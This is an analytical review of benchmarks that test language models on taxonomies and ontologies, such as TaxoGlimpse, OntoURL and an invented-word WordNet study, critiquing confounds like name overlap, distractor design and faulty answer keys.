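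### Five questions about Hailu and its ancestors

Hailu is a dialect of Hakka Chinese spoken mainly in Taiwan. In their preprint, Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 about each link from Hailu up to the root of its language family in Glottolog.

| Child | Parent | GPT-4 | Words in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinitic | Sino-Tibetan | Correct | None |
| Classical-Middle-Modern-Sinitic | Sinitic | Correct | Sinitic |
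| Middle-Modern-Sinitic | Classical-Middle-Modern-Sinitic | Correct | Middle, Modern, Sinitic |
| Hakka-Chinese | Middle-Modern-Sinitic | Wrong | None |
| Hailu | Hakka-Chinese | Wrong | None |

Sun and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is more knowledgeable near the root. Similarity between the names explains the results about as well. Two of the three correct answers require no knowledge of Chinese, because one name contains the other or most of it. The third concerns a link that any introduction to the Sino-Tibetan languages would mention. In both errors, the names have nothing in common.

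The error on Hakka-Chinese is also ambiguous. "Sinitic" is the linguists' term for the Chinese languages, and GPT-4 may well have been able to identify Hakka as one of them. It may have failed only because of the label "Middle-Modern-Sinitic", which few people outside historical linguistics would use. Asking whether Hakka is Sinitic would have settled this, but that question skips two levels of the taxonomy.

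### Products, diseases and species at every level

The experiment with individual items tests depth better, because Sun and colleagues asked about the same item at several levels. Besides products from the two shopping taxonomies, they used the lowest categories of four other taxonomies as items: diseases with a particular cause in ICD-10-CM, species in NCBI, languages and dialects in Glottolog, and specific adverse events in OAE.

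Accuracy again falls from the root to the leaves, except in OAE and NCBI. The item stays the same while the category in the question changes, so the rarity of the item's name can't explain why a model does worse at the lower levels. (Items on shorter branches drop out of the lowest levels, so the groups aren't perfectly matched.) Lower-level categories usually have less common names, and the false categories are closer to the true one. A brand name may identify a product as stationery but not show whether it is a pencil or a pen.

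When the item is a species, the lowest-level question is, for example, whether *Verbascum chaixii* is a type of *Verbascum*, as in the main benchmark. Any help from the shared name is therefore present in both experiments, so the two exceptions do not independently confirm the earlier ones.

### Whether depth causes the decline

Depth can't affect an answer directly, because a question names two categories without mentioning their levels. The benchmark's NCBI tree omits the eudicots and the asterids. Adding them would move the figwort family from level 4 to level 6, but the wording of the question about whether the family belongs to Lamiales would not change. Any effect of depth has to come through something that tends to change with it.

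One candidate is how often people write about a category. *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models* (2021) found that most of the older models it tested scored lower as concepts became more specific. Its suggested explanation is that a model learns about animals from every text about dogs, cats or chihuahuas, but learns about a particular variety of chihuahua only from texts on that variety. This seems plausible to me as a general account, and it would make rarity

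 part of the way depth works rather than a rival explanation. It doesn't always hold, though. Felidae, the cat family, is at level 4 of the NCBI tree, while Loricifera, a phylum of microscopic sea animals, is at level 1, and far more people write about cats.

Models can also do worse on broad categories than on narrow ones. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) found in *The LLM Bottleneck* that many open-source models lack knowledge of even well-established biological taxonomies. In their example, a model with vision recognises an anemone fish but not a vertebrate.

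By design, the wrong options in hard questions are more similar to the correct parent at deeper levels. A hard question at level 1 might pair Kitchen & Dining with a root as remote as Electronics, while one further down might pair Pot & Pan Lids with Cookware. On Google's taxonomy, GPT-4 misses 14.3% of the hard questions, counting abstentions, but only 3.8% of the easy ones. Even if all of the roughly 82 easy questions it misses were at the lowest level, it would still score 87% there. Most of its errors on Google's taxonomy therefore depend on close false parents, and depth has little effect without them.

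On Glottolog, by contrast, GPT-4 misses 37.4% of the hard questions and 29.0% of the easy ones, so the closeness of the false parents to the true one explains much less of the error. Rare names, abstention and unfamiliar labels are more likely explanations.

The NCBI tree falls between the two. GPT-4 scores 0.789 on the easy NCBI questions, so it must have answered at least 63% correctly at levels 3 to 5, even if it scored perfectly at the other three levels. If it scored 90% at the other levels, it would have needed about 71% at levels 3 to 5. GPT-4's near-chance results at the middle ranks are therefore limited to hard questions.

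A classification may also be less settled at lower levels, in which case some "errors" are disagreements with the answer key. A little evidence on this comes from *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026), which measured how far annotators agreed when they applied model-generated taxonomies to software engineering material. On a four-layer taxonomy of software issues made with one method, agreement fell from 0.469 at the top layer to 0.372 at the bottom. With another method it stayed fairly stable, so greater depth doesn't always reduce agreement. Nobody seems to have measured this for the ten taxonomies in TaxoGlimpse.

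Separating these influences would take a model of individual answers rather than a curve of averages. If *p* is the probability of a correct answer, a researcher could fit

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × depth + b₂ × rarity + b₃ × similarity + b₄ × overlap + b₅ × dispute

Rarity could be measured by the number of pages on which child and parent appear together, similarity by how close the false parent is to the true one, overlap by the words that child and parent share, and dispute by how often experts place the child elsewhere. If *b*₁ fell to about zero once these terms were included, the apparent effect of depth would have come from them. The sample would need plenty of rare categories near the root, such as Loricifera, and common ones near the leaves, such as Felidae, because otherwise depth and rarity would be too closely correlated to separate their effects.

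An easier test would be to repeat the experiment with individual items but always take the false category from under a different root. The items would stay the same at every level, and the false categories would always be distant from the true ones. If accuracy still fell towards the leaves, the most likely reason would be that the category names there are rarer.

The cause matters less to someone who only wants to know where a model will make mistakes. Narrow categories usually have rarer names and are more similar to neighbouring categories, so a shop that uses a model for the narrowest categories in its taxonomy will face both problems.

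### Handing the lower levels to a model

Sun and colleagues recommend language models for the lower levels of everyday taxonomies, where the models tend to be least accurate. The argument for this is that those levels contain most of the categories, and that accuracy of around 80% may be good enough for shopping.

Their trial with Llama-2-70B on Amazon's taxonomy shows roughly what that would mean for a customer. Precision (the share of returned products that were right) was 0.713, and recall (the share of the right products that were returned) was 0.792. At those rates, a customer looking for a category of 100 pencils would get a list of about 111 products, with 79 of the pencils, 32 other products, and 21 pencils missing.

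The trial skipped the step of finding the category Stationery from "Pencil", for which Sun and colleagues cite an accuracy of over 70%. If that step worked 70% of the time and returned no pencils when it failed, overall recall would drop from 79% to about 55%. Recall may be even lower in practice, because the 70% comes from yes/no questions, where random guessing would get 50%, while a working system would have to choose among 13,579 categories at level 3.

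The trial also has no baseline. A program that returned all the stationery would have perfect recall, and its precision would equal the share of pencils in the list. If a typical parent category has only two or three categories below it, that share could be high. Without a baseline, the precision of 0.713 is little evidence of how much the model contributed.

Sun and colleagues' results give limited support to their expectation that further training will fix most of the remaining errors in everyday fields, and to their suggestion that people may soon not need to build these taxonomies by hand. On the hard Amazon questions, LLMs4OL makes 31% fewer errors than Flan-T5-3B, the model it started from, but still gets 15% wrong. It makes 15% fewer errors than Flan-T5-3B on Google's hard questions and 5% fewer on eBay's.

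Judging a link is also easier for models than building a tree. *TaxoBench* (2026) gave models material to organise and compared their taxonomies with experts'. The experts' trees averaged 4.86 levels, and the models' averages ranged from 2.99 to 3.97. When the prompt asked for a set depth, GPT-5 reached 4.86 levels, but its grouping matched the experts' less well than before. Two-thirds of its leaves held a single item, compared with 17% of the experts'. That last test did not include the newest models, which may do better. Still, the result is a reason for caution about leaving the lowest levels to a model, because GPT-5 could add categories there without organising the material better.

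The advice to keep explicit trees in specialist fields is better supported, at least for the models of 2024. It fits the fields Sun and colleagues name, which are languages, computer science, geography and biology. They also propose that in these fields a model handle the categories near the root and an explicit tree keep those near the leaves. That division suits Glottolog, where accuracy falls steadily towards the leaves. In the NCBI tree, explicit links would be most useful in the middle, between class and genus, since a species' name usually reveals its genus.

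## Experiments on the part played by names

A short computer program could place *Verbascum chaixii* in *Verbascum* by answering yes when the child and parent names share a word and no when they don't. Without any knowledge of plants or animals, it would do very well on species-to-genus questions, where most models suddenly improve.

The table applies the rule to true parent-child pairs from other taxonomies, ignoring the "&" sign. Most of the pairs come from the example chains that Sun and colleagues print. The cat food pair comes from a list of Google's categories published by Feedonomics, a company that manages product listings for online shops.

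| Taxonomy | Child | Parent | Shared words | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAE | blood phosphate abnormal AE | blood phosphorus abnormal AE | blood, abnormal, AE | Right |
| OAE | electrolyte lab test abnormal AE | investigation result abnormal AE | abnormal, AE | Right |
| ICD-10-CM | Cholera due to Vibrio cholerae 01, biovar cholerae | Cholera | Cholera | Right |
| ICD-10-CM | Cholera | Intestinal infectious diseases | None | Wrong |
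| ICD-10-CM | Intestinal infectious diseases | Certain infectious & parasitic diseases | infectious, diseases | Right |
| Google | Cat Food | Cat Supplies | Cat | Right |
| Google | Pot & Pan Lids | Cookware Accessories | None | Wrong |

### What a word-matching baseline would show

Half of the yes/no questions have a false parent, so the rule's score also depends on how often a child shares a word with the wrong category. If a share *t* of the true pairs and a share *f* of the false pairs have a word in common, then

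accuracy = (t + 1 − f) / 2

For species and genera, *t* is close to 1 and *f* is close to 0, so the score is near 100%. In OAE, every name in the example chain ends in "AE". If the other names do too, the rule gives yes for every question and scores 50%, despite its perfect result in the table. This repetition is part of the ontology's design. *OAE*, the paper that describes it, lists types such as "eye adverse event" and "severe adverse event", whose names add a word to the broader category's name.

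A fairer program would ignore words that occur in most of a taxonomy's names. It could choose between blood phosphorus and blood sodium as the parent of blood phosphate by comparing three-letter strings, since "phosphate" shares four with "phosphorus" (pho, hos, osp and sph) and none with "sodium". Counting shared words would help in ICD-10-CM, where "Intestinal infectious diseases" shares two words with its true root but only one with a false root such as "Diseases of the nervous system".

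A match between names can also point to a true parent that the answer key marks as false. *Statistical and Ontological Analysis of Adverse Events* explains that OAE's curators enter only one parent for each category and leave software to infer any others. They entered "liver inflammation AE" under "inflammation AE", and the software inferred that it also belongs under "liver AE". A benchmark that used only the entered links could present "liver AE" as a false parent and mark a correct "yes" as an error.

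A benchmark should therefore report the score of a word-matching program on the same questions, level by level and separately for easy and hard negatives. On multiple-choice questions, the program would pick the option that shares the most words with the question and guess if there is a tie. A model's score of 0.90 is little evidence of knowledge if the program scores 0.95, but would be impressive if the program scores 0.50. Reporting the model's accuracy on the questions the program gets wrong, such as the one about cholera and intestinal infections, would also help. Sun and colleagues report scores only for language models, without this baseline.

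### Macarons under an invented name

A more drastic way to study names is to replace them. Mai, Chu and Paulheim (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Adapt to Domains?*, rewrote parts of WordNet, a database of English word meanings linked by is-a and other relations. They wanted to know whether models infer relations from the text they are given or rely on word meanings learned in training.

They chose three domains: sweets (244 concepts), football (937) and musical instruments (1,366). For sweets, their program started from "sugar" and two senses of "sweet", and followed links to related concepts for up to five steps. It then searched each concept's definition for words naming other concepts in the collection. In their example, the macaron is defined as "a sweet meringue-based confection" made with egg white, sugar, almond and food colouring, and the words to replace were "sweet", "confection" and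 "sugar".

The program then invented new names, starting with concepts whose definitions mentioned nothing else in the collection. It left those definitions unchanged. Next, it rewrote any definition whose relevant words already had new names, and it repeated this step until it had covered every concept. When the remaining definitions all depended on each other, it named one concept at random and continued.

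The macaron became a "twiglomptoroa", defined as "a becsverdecoroa meringue-based becsverdecoroal". Sugar became "shifbousadu stintsobroa", while egg white, almond and food colouring kept their names. Each invented name stood for the same concept throughout, so the relations between concepts did not change. A reader who didn't know the new words could still learn from the definition that a twiglomptoroa is a kind of becsverdecoroal.

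Mai and colleagues set two tasks. In relation extraction, the model read one concept's definition and listed the is-a and part-of relations in it. In taxonomy discovery, it read the names and definitions of two concepts and judged whether the first was a subclass of the second, directly or through intermediate concepts. The second task resembles TaxoGlimpse's yes/no questions, except that those include no definitions.

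### Scores on real and invented words

The five models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Falcon-40B, Llama-2-13B and Zephyr-7B-β, a small open model. GPT-4 was slow and expensive to run, so it was used only for the sweets test. The table gives F1 scores for taxonomy discovery, averaged over the "true" and "false" answers, first with real words and then with invented ones.

| Model | Sweets | Football | Music |
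|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.940 → 0.446 | 0.648 → 0.333 | 0.818 → 0.361 |
| GPT-4 | 0.945 → 0.566 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Falcon-40B | 0.598 → 0.574 | 0.637 → 0.478 | 0.613 → 0.480 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.750 → 0.444 | 0.809 → 0.504 | 0.790 → 0.465 |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 0.898 → 0.621 | 0.759 → 0.469 | 0.778 → 0.523 |

Every score falls on invented words, though Falcon-40B's on sweets hardly changes. F1 is hard to compare with guessing, because on a balanced test a model that always gives the same answer scores about 0.33 and one that guesses at random scores about 0.5. The published recall figures are easier to interpret because they average the share of true links a model accepts and the share of false links it rejects, so both strategies score 0.5. On invented words, recall lies between 0.447 and 0.634 for every model and domain, and GPT-4's drops from 0.943 to 0.576. On football, GPT-3.5's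 recall of 0.505 and F1 of 0.333 suggest that it gave the same answer to nearly every question.

The results for relation extraction are less dramatic. On sweets, GPT-3.5's F1 falls from 0.228 to 0.115 and GPT-4's from 0.251 to 0.207. GPT-4's drop is less than a fifth, although Mai and colleagues describe the scores as practically halved in each case. The scores are low even with real words, largely because WordNet omits many valid relations. For example, WordNet's definition of a toffee apple begins with "an apple", but it lists the toffee apple only under sweet and confection, so extracting "a toffee apple is an apple" counts as an error.

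The real and invented versions contain the same relations, so a model that worked only from the definitions should do equally well on both. A large drop on the invented version shows that the model had relied on what it already knew about the words. Judging by its F1 scores, GPT-4 still extracted most of the relations it had found with the real words, so Mai and colleagues' conclusion that models without extra training do not reason over the relations between concepts is too strong.

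TaxoGlimpse is meant to measure knowledge, so a model that knows what a macaron is should use that knowledge to answer. The experiment also can't show how much of a model's score comes from words shared by child and parent, because it removes the shared words and the familiar meanings together. A better test of name overlap would keep the category and change only its label, by asking whether the nettle-leaved mullein, rather than *Verbascum chaixii*, is a type of *Verbascum*. The question would still use real words, but answering it would require some knowledge of botany.

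### Training on invented words

Mai and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on taxonomy discovery. They trained the models on half the concepts in each domain and tested them on the remaining relations.

| Model and vocabulary | Sweets | Football | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B, real | 0.388 → 0.907 | 0.325 → 0.868 | 0.327 → 0.874 |
| Falcon-7B, invented | 0.352 → 0.655 | 0.309 → 0.679 | 0.300 → 0.683 |
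| Zephyr-7B-β, real | 0.853 → 0.897 | 0.618 → 0.939 | 0.674 → 0.940 |
| Zephyr-7B-β, invented | 0.500 → 0.796 | 0.535 → 0.817 | 0.479 → 0.839 |

Some of the gain on invented words may come from learning which of them usually appear as parents. If "becsverdecoroal" was often the broader concept in training, a model could favour it in the test without using any definition. This explanation works less well across domains, where most of the vocabulary differs, so Mai and colleagues trained Zephyr on one invented domain and tested it on another. F1 rose in every case except music to sweets, by between 14% (football to sweets) and 32% (music to football).

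They attribute the improvement to emerging reasoning abilities, but a form of word matching could also explain much of it. The definition of a twiglomptoroa contains its parent's name, so a model could learn to answer yes whenever the second concept's name appears in the first concept's definition. This rule would work in any domain. It would also produce some false positives, as with the toffee apple and "apple", and the transferred models did tend to gain recall and lose precision. Looking for the parent's name is a reasonable way to use a definition, but it requires much less than understanding how the concepts relate.

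A program that followed this rule would score about the same on real and invented words, because the replacements preserve most of the matches. Its score would show how many of the questions a model could answer from the wording alone.

### Whether invented words are merely hard to read

The drop could also occur because the text is hard to process. A model splits "becsverdecoroal" into several pieces that it has rarely or never seen together, and must keep track of them while comparing two definitions full of similar strings. It could therefore fail even if it would reason correctly about the same relations in plainer words.

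A change of score after a replacement can reflect confusion or lost information as well as reliance on familiar words. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions in which placeholders or substitute names hid details. In one case, a model correctly answered "United Kingdom" until a placeholder replaced the word "Europe", and then it gave a made-up placeholder instead of a country. In other cases the answer improved by coincidence.

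The fine-tuning results partly address the objection. Zephyr reached about 0.8 on all three invented vocabularies, so the definitions still contained enough information for most questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model could learn to use it. But the training may also have taught Zephyr to handle strange strings, so its score doesn't show that the untrained model could read them. Even after training, Zephyr scored 10 to 12 points lower on invented words than on real ones, and Falcon-7B scored 19 to 25 points lower. Unfamiliar spelling and missing word knowledge could both contribute to these gaps.

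Better controls would separate the two. One control would replace the same number of words that don't affect the answer, such as "granulated" and "colouring" in the macaron's definition, and measure how much accuracy drops. Another would use real words in the wrong places. *QSTRBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about space and time, swaps the names of spatial relations with each other in one experiment. This keeps the spelling familiar, but the model has to ignore the words' usual meanings. *KG-LLM-Bench* (2025) avoids that conflict by giving the entities in a set of historical facts natural-sounding pseudonyms. If a macaron were called a "Bellona" instead of a "twiglomptoroa", the name would be much easier to read and nearly as uninformative.

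### Newer models and nonsense words

Mai and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or earlier, and a limited search found no repeat of their experiment with newer ones. Related work suggests that newer models could produce quite different results. In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) replaced the content words of 150 passages with nonsense and asked GPT-5.1 to translate them into normal English. The translations had an average similarity of 0.59 to the originals, compared with 0.43 to random passages of the same genre. They report that only reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did this well. Models tuned to follow instructions but not to reason did it badly, and base models, which have had no such tuning, could not do it at all.

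Nonsense words can also make some problems slower to solve rather than impossible. In *ALBI* (2026), three models proposed logical rules to fit a set of examples and revised them after each failed test. They still solved every task when meaningless identifiers replaced the meaningful names, but they needed more attempts. GPT 5.4 Pro's average rose from 1.4 to 1.9, and Claude's from 1.5 to 2.5. Finding rules is a different skill from classifying sweets, and these models could correct their mistakes, unlike those in Mai and colleagues' study.

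If newer models show a smaller drop, however, it might be because they work out what the invented words stand for rather than because they reason from the definitions. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) gave a model a nonsense version of a social media post about whether a Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw. The post was too recent to have been in the training data, but restoring the single word "Netherlands" brought the model's translation much closer to the original. The definition of a twiglomptoroa still mentions meringue, egg white, almond and food colouring, so a strong model could recognise the macaron and answer from memory, which the invented names were supposed to prevent.

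Anyone repeating the experiment would therefore have to hide the ingredients as well, or use a taxonomy with no real counterpart. *DERELAB* (2026) fills its hierarchies with invented words and tests whether models can tell which properties a category inherits from the categories above it. Some of its presets copy the shape of real hierarchies, so a researcher would still need to check that a model can't recognise the original from its shape.

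## Questions drawn from many specialist ontologies

Hierarchies of invented words can show how a model reasons about categories, but not what it knows about real fields. TaxoGlimpse covers six specialist fields, with one taxonomy for each. *OntoURL* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is much broader, with 58,981 questions drawn from 40 expert-made ontologies in eight domains: science, medicine, business and finance, the environment, arts and entertainment, food and agriculture, society, and law. The ontologies range from the Gene Ontology, a very large vocabulary for what genes do, to small ones about comic books and video games.

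All 20 models tested are available for anyone to download. Fourteen are general models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Two, called Ollm, had further training to build taxonomies, and four had further training on law, finance, biology or medicine.

The questions fall into 15 tasks in three groups. In the "understanding" tasks, the model picks out something written in the ontology, such as a category's definition or its parent. In the "reasoning" tasks, it picks out something that follows from the ontology but isn't written in it. In the "learning" tasks, it writes part of an ontology, for example by arranging a list of categories into a hierarchy.

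### From an ontology to a question

A program first extracts the stated facts from each ontology, such as that a basenji is a dog. For the reasoning tasks, Zhang and colleagues also run HermiT, a logical reasoner that works out what follows from a set of definitions and rules. If the ontology states that a basenji is a dog and that a dog is a canid, HermiT adds that a basenji is a canid. Templates then turn the facts into questions, and the program adds three wrong options to each multiple-choice question.

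In the final filtering step, Zhang and colleagues select categories with a probability that depends on depth, so that abstract categories near the root don't dominate. They don't print the weights or report scores by level, so readers can't tell from OntoURL whether accuracy falls towards the leaves. They also allow at most five questions per category in each task, and at most 500 per task from any one ontology. Without the second limit, the Gene Ontology and a few other very large ontologies could have supplied most of the benchmark.

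Three experts checked samples of the resulting questions and found the content of 95.4% acceptable. One of the paper's illustrations shows a possible fault in the rest. It places the testa (a seed's outer coat) under seed coat, seed coat under seed, and seed under plant embryo, which leads to the conclusion that the testa is a kind of plant embryo. The logic is valid, but a seed coat is a part of a seed, not a kind of seed. If the program also treated parts as kinds in the questions, some correct answers would be marked wrong.

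### Stated links, inferred links and logical rules

The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 16 models for which Zhang and colleagues report full results. These scores come from prompts without worked examples.

| Task | Questions | Score from guessing | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated relations between categories | 9,201 | 25% | 84.4–94.1% |
| Inferred relations between categories | 8,208 | 25% | 64.2–92.1% |
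| Stated category of an individual thing | 2,475 | 25% | 81.4–92.6% |
| Inferred category of an individual thing | 3,793 | 25% | 53.1–77.5% |
| Conclusions from logical rules | 6,517 | 25% | 56.6–75.6% |
| Whether a logical expression is possible | 2,560 | 50% | 51.1–68.9% |

The questions in the first row are the most similar to those in TaxoGlimpse, although some are about categories that exclude each other or mean the same thing. Even Qwen2.5-3B, one of the smallest models, scores 86.3% on them.

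Every model does worse on inferred relations than on stated ones. Zhang and colleagues report a usual difference of 3 to 4 points, but the average over the 16 models is about 7, because the weaker models lose much more. Ollm-arxiv loses 20 points, while Qwen2.5-72B, the best model overall, loses only half a point. This small loss doesn't show that Qwen2.5-72B reasons almost perfectly, because the question doesn't state the intermediate links, and a model trained on text saying that basenjis are canids can answer without using the fact that they are dogs.

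Adding four worked examples to the prompt again widens the gap between stated and inferred relations. Qwen2.5-72B's score rises from 92.6% to 95.0% on stated relations but falls from 92.1% to 87.7% on inferred ones, and LLaMA3.3-70B shows the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the fall. The examples may lead models to choose the nearest parent when the right answer is a more distant ancestor.

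The low scores for individual things may reflect the answer key more than the models' inference. One question asks the model to classify Pajubá, a form of slang used by LGBT people in Brazil. The correct answer is "multi-organism behavior", and the other options are "X0 sex-determination system", "ze/mer/zemself pronouns" and "leather subculture". A person who knew what Pajubá is could still hesitate, since few people would think of slang as behaviour that involves several organisms.

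Logical expressions are the hardest of the six tasks after adjusting for guessing. The best score, 68.9%, is 38% of the way from chance to a perfect score, compared with 67% for the best score on logical rules. One expression requires something to have exactly zero and also three of the same item, and knowledge of the field doesn't help a model detect that contradiction.

"Reasoning" questions are not always harder, though. Zhang and colleagues pair an understanding task, in which the model must say which category a property belongs to, with a reasoning task about the constraints on properties. Of the 16 models, 15 score higher on the reasoning task. In the printed example, the model must say where a chain of two linked properties leads, but the question already includes the fact that the second property leads to "Molecular Abnormality", so the model only has to copy the answer.

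### Near-zero scores for building a hierarchy

In the hierarchy task, the model receives a list of categories, often with definitions, and must write the links between them as triples such as (Library, subClassOf, Organization). Zhang and colleagues score the triples by F1. Without examples, no model scores above 1.6 out of 100, and most score 0.1.

A model that can pick the right parent nine times out of ten should be better at listing parents than its score indicates. One of the printed answers suggests that the scoring may be partly responsible. Given a list of bones, Qwen2.5-32B wrote (ilium, isa, endochondral bone), where the answer key has (ilium, subClassOf, endochondral bone). The two mean the same thing, and the instructions call for a subject, a predicate and an object without specifying which predicate to use. Under exact matching, the model would get no credit for this link or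 for three others that it also had right. It also made real mistakes, such as reversing the link between limb bones and a broader group.

Qwen2.5-72B's score rises from 0.1 to 15.1 with two examples in the prompt and to 46.5 with four. Four examples can't teach a model anatomy, so most of the original failure must have come from not knowing the expected form of the answer. The remaining errors are harder to interpret because the answer keys are also faulty. The key for a set of comic-book categories classifies "listened" as a kind of agent and includes "organización formal", which isn't on the list the model received.

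Scores for writing definitions have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues score models' definitions by ROUGE-L, which rewards long sequences of words shared with the official text. The official definition of one infant formula is a string of database notes on its viscosity, heat treatment and label claims. A clear description of infant formula would score low because it would share few words with those notes.

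### Biology and law against medicine and finance

Zhang and colleagues compare four domains using two general models and the four models trained for a domain, but they publish the results only as a chart. The models do worse in biology and law than in medicine and finance, and worst in biology. Zhang and colleagues suggest that biology is more complex and requires more specialised knowledge.

The domains overlap, which weakens that explanation. The medical group contains the Foundational Model of Anatomy, while the science group contains Uberon, another anatomy ontology. The legal group includes an ontology of public procurement that extends a Czech ontology of public contracts, and the business group also includes an ontology of public contracts. Only 2.1% of the questions are in the legal group, and they come from four small ontologies. They average 60 words, about twice the length of those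 in medicine or finance, so the legal set may contain more of the long, difficult tasks.

The order nonetheless matches one of TaxoGlimpse's findings, that models handle disease classifications better than classifications of organisms. Neither result shows whether this is because people write more about diseases or because the medical questions are easier.

OntoURL has no classification of research topics to compare with ACM-CCS. The benchmark by Aggarwal et al. covers research topics, but only in engineering, so it doesn't allow a comparison with other fields.

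The general models mostly beat the models trained for a single domain, even at similar sizes and especially on reasoning. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that specialised training can erode a model's general ability. The comparison doesn't establish that, because it sets general models from the Qwen2.5 family against specialised models from outside it. BioMistral and the two Ollm models, for example, started from Mistral-7B, so only a comparison with the original Mistral-7B would show what the extra training did. When Sun and colleagues compared a model with the version it started from, they found that training on taxonomies had improved its scores.

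A revised abstract of *OntoURL* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2025), dated October 2025, reports a smaller benchmark of 57,303 questions and adds a comparison with people. The models did better than the people at understanding and reasoning but worse at most of the learning tasks. The value of this comparison depends on who the people were, since a botanist and an accountant would get very different scores on the Plant Ontology. The revised abstract also describes the models' results more mildly, changing "substantial weaknesses" in reasoning and learning to "weaknesses" and dropping the mention of "fundamental limitations".

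### Wrong options checked by a logical reasoner

In *Ontology-Grounded, Reasoner-Verified Benchmarks for Evaluating LLM Reasoning in Scientific AI*, Vaidya, Grimm and colleagues (2026) object that the wrong options in OntoURL's multiple-choice questions are mostly names of related categories and have not been formally checked. They add that a model can often answer by recalling a name. Their own questions use whole definitions as options, and they check every wrong option with the automated reasoner HermiT.

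The main example comes from PMDco, an ontology of materials science. A grain boundary is the surface where two crystals in a metal meet at an angle, and the ontology defines it as having exactly two members, each a crystal with some angle of misalignment. The program makes wrong options by changing one element of the definition at a time. It can replace "crystal" with a broader, narrower or neighbouring category, change "two" to "one" or "three", or replace "exactly two" with "some". GPT-4.1 then rewrites the results as fluent English.

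For a category A with definition C and altered definition C′, the reasoner checks whether everything in A must fit C′, whether anything in A could fit C′, and whether C and C′ imply each other. It discards altered definitions that are equivalent to the right answer or are both true and more specific. The rest fall into four groups.

| Relation of the altered definition to the ontology | Example for grain boundary | Pizza | PMDco | Diseases |
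|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts it | Exactly one crystal | 43.5% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Neither follows from it nor contradicts it | Exactly two alloy crystals | 20.2% | 61.4% | 45.7% |
| Follows from it, but is vaguer than the right answer | Some crystal | 35.1% | 36.8% | 52.3% |
| Follows from it, but describes something else | Part of a larger mass of crystals | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Vaidya and colleagues overstate when they describe every wrong option as formally verified to be incorrect. The options in the last two rows are true according to the ontology, and count as wrong only because the questions ask which option "best describes" the category and another option does so better. Those in the second row are unproven rather than false. For example, a grain boundary in an alloy may well lie between two alloy crystals. In the two scientific ontologies, fewer than 2% of the wrong options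 conflict with the ontology. The reasoner does guarantee that no wrong option is equivalent to the right answer or is a more precise true description. Zhang and colleagues have no such guarantee for OntoURL.

The options alone can also hint at the right answer, which tends to have the most in common with the other three because each wrong option differs from it in one element. For the grain boundary, the options might be "exactly two crystals", "exactly one crystal", "some crystal" and "exactly two alloy crystals". "Exactly two" is the most common quantity and plain "crystal" the most common category, and combining them gives the right answer without any knowledge of metallurgy. A program that chose answers this way would probably beat the 25% expected from guessing, but Vaidya and colleagues report no such baseline.

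They produced 112 questions from a teaching ontology about pizza, 2,491 from PMDco and 15,216 from the Human Disease Ontology. Six models answered them, one of them in two modes.

| Model | Pizza | PMDco | Diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 46.4% | 45.7% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 51.8% | 41.1% | 53.7% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B, reasoning off | 54.5% | 53.8% | 65.9% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B, reasoning on | 62.5% | 59.5% | 68.4% |
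| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 54.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.6% | 64.2% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.8% | 74.9% | 75.3% |

Pizza is the closest of these subjects to an everyday field. All the models score higher on it than on materials science, but most of the differences are smaller than pizza's margin of error, which is about nine points because there are only 112 questions. In four of the seven rows, the score is higher on diseases than on pizza. Scores on diseases are also higher than on materials science in every row, but the subject may not be the reason, since the disease definitions are simpler on average and have a different mix of wrong options.

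Longer reasoning raised Qwen's score by 8 points on pizza, 6 on materials and 2.5 on diseases, but in TaxoGlimpse, asking GPT-4 to think step by step did not help. Comparing four versions of a definition gives a model more to reason about than judging a single link does. The task still depends heavily on knowledge, because the prompt contains none of the ontology's rules and the categories keep their real names. Vaidya and colleagues kept the names to match how scientists use such systems.

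The quality check on the questions' wording was limited. GPT-5.4 rated each question, and Vaidya and colleagues dropped those that averaged below 3 out of 5. One human expert rated 20 of the materials questions, and those ratings differed from the model's by an average of 1.33 points. Even after filtering, the disease questions averaged only 2.27 for relevance to medicine.

### Why the same kind of question looks easy in one benchmark and hard in another

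GPT-4 scores about 65% on TaxoGlimpse's hard yes/no questions about organisms, while much smaller models score above 84% on OntoURL's questions about stated relations. The two benchmarks differ in question format, whether models can reply "I don't know", the wrong answers offered, the age of the models tested and the fields covered. Existing results can separate the effects of some of these differences.

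Format and abstention explain only part of the difference. TaxoGlimpse also has four-option questions, and the Llama models almost never abstained on them. Llama-3-8B averaged 67% on those questions and Llama-3-70B averaged 79%, including the easier everyday taxonomies. Their successors, LLaMA3.1-8B and LLaMA3.3-70B, score 87% and 94% on OntoURL's stated relations, which is 20 and 15 points higher in the same format.

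The age of the models probably doesn't explain all of that. Qwen2.5-3B scored 86.3% in OntoURL, which is higher than GPT-4's average of 84% on TaxoGlimpse's multiple-choice questions. A model with 3 billion parameters is unlikely to know more about specialist classifications than GPT-4, so OntoURL's questions are probably easier.

The wrong options are the most likely reason. In TaxoGlimpse's multiple-choice questions, they are always siblings of the true parent. Zhang and colleagues describe their wrong options as plausible and closely related, but their printed example doesn't fit that description well. It asks for the parent of "regulation of leukocyte differentiation", the control of how white blood cells develop. The right answer is "regulation of hemopoiesis", the control of blood formation. Two of the wrong options are malformations of the parathyroid gland and the brain's olfactory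 lobe. The third, "positive regulation of G protein-coupled receptor signaling pathway", is also a form of regulation. A program that only matched words would narrow the choice to two, and a model that connected leukocytes with blood would get the answer.

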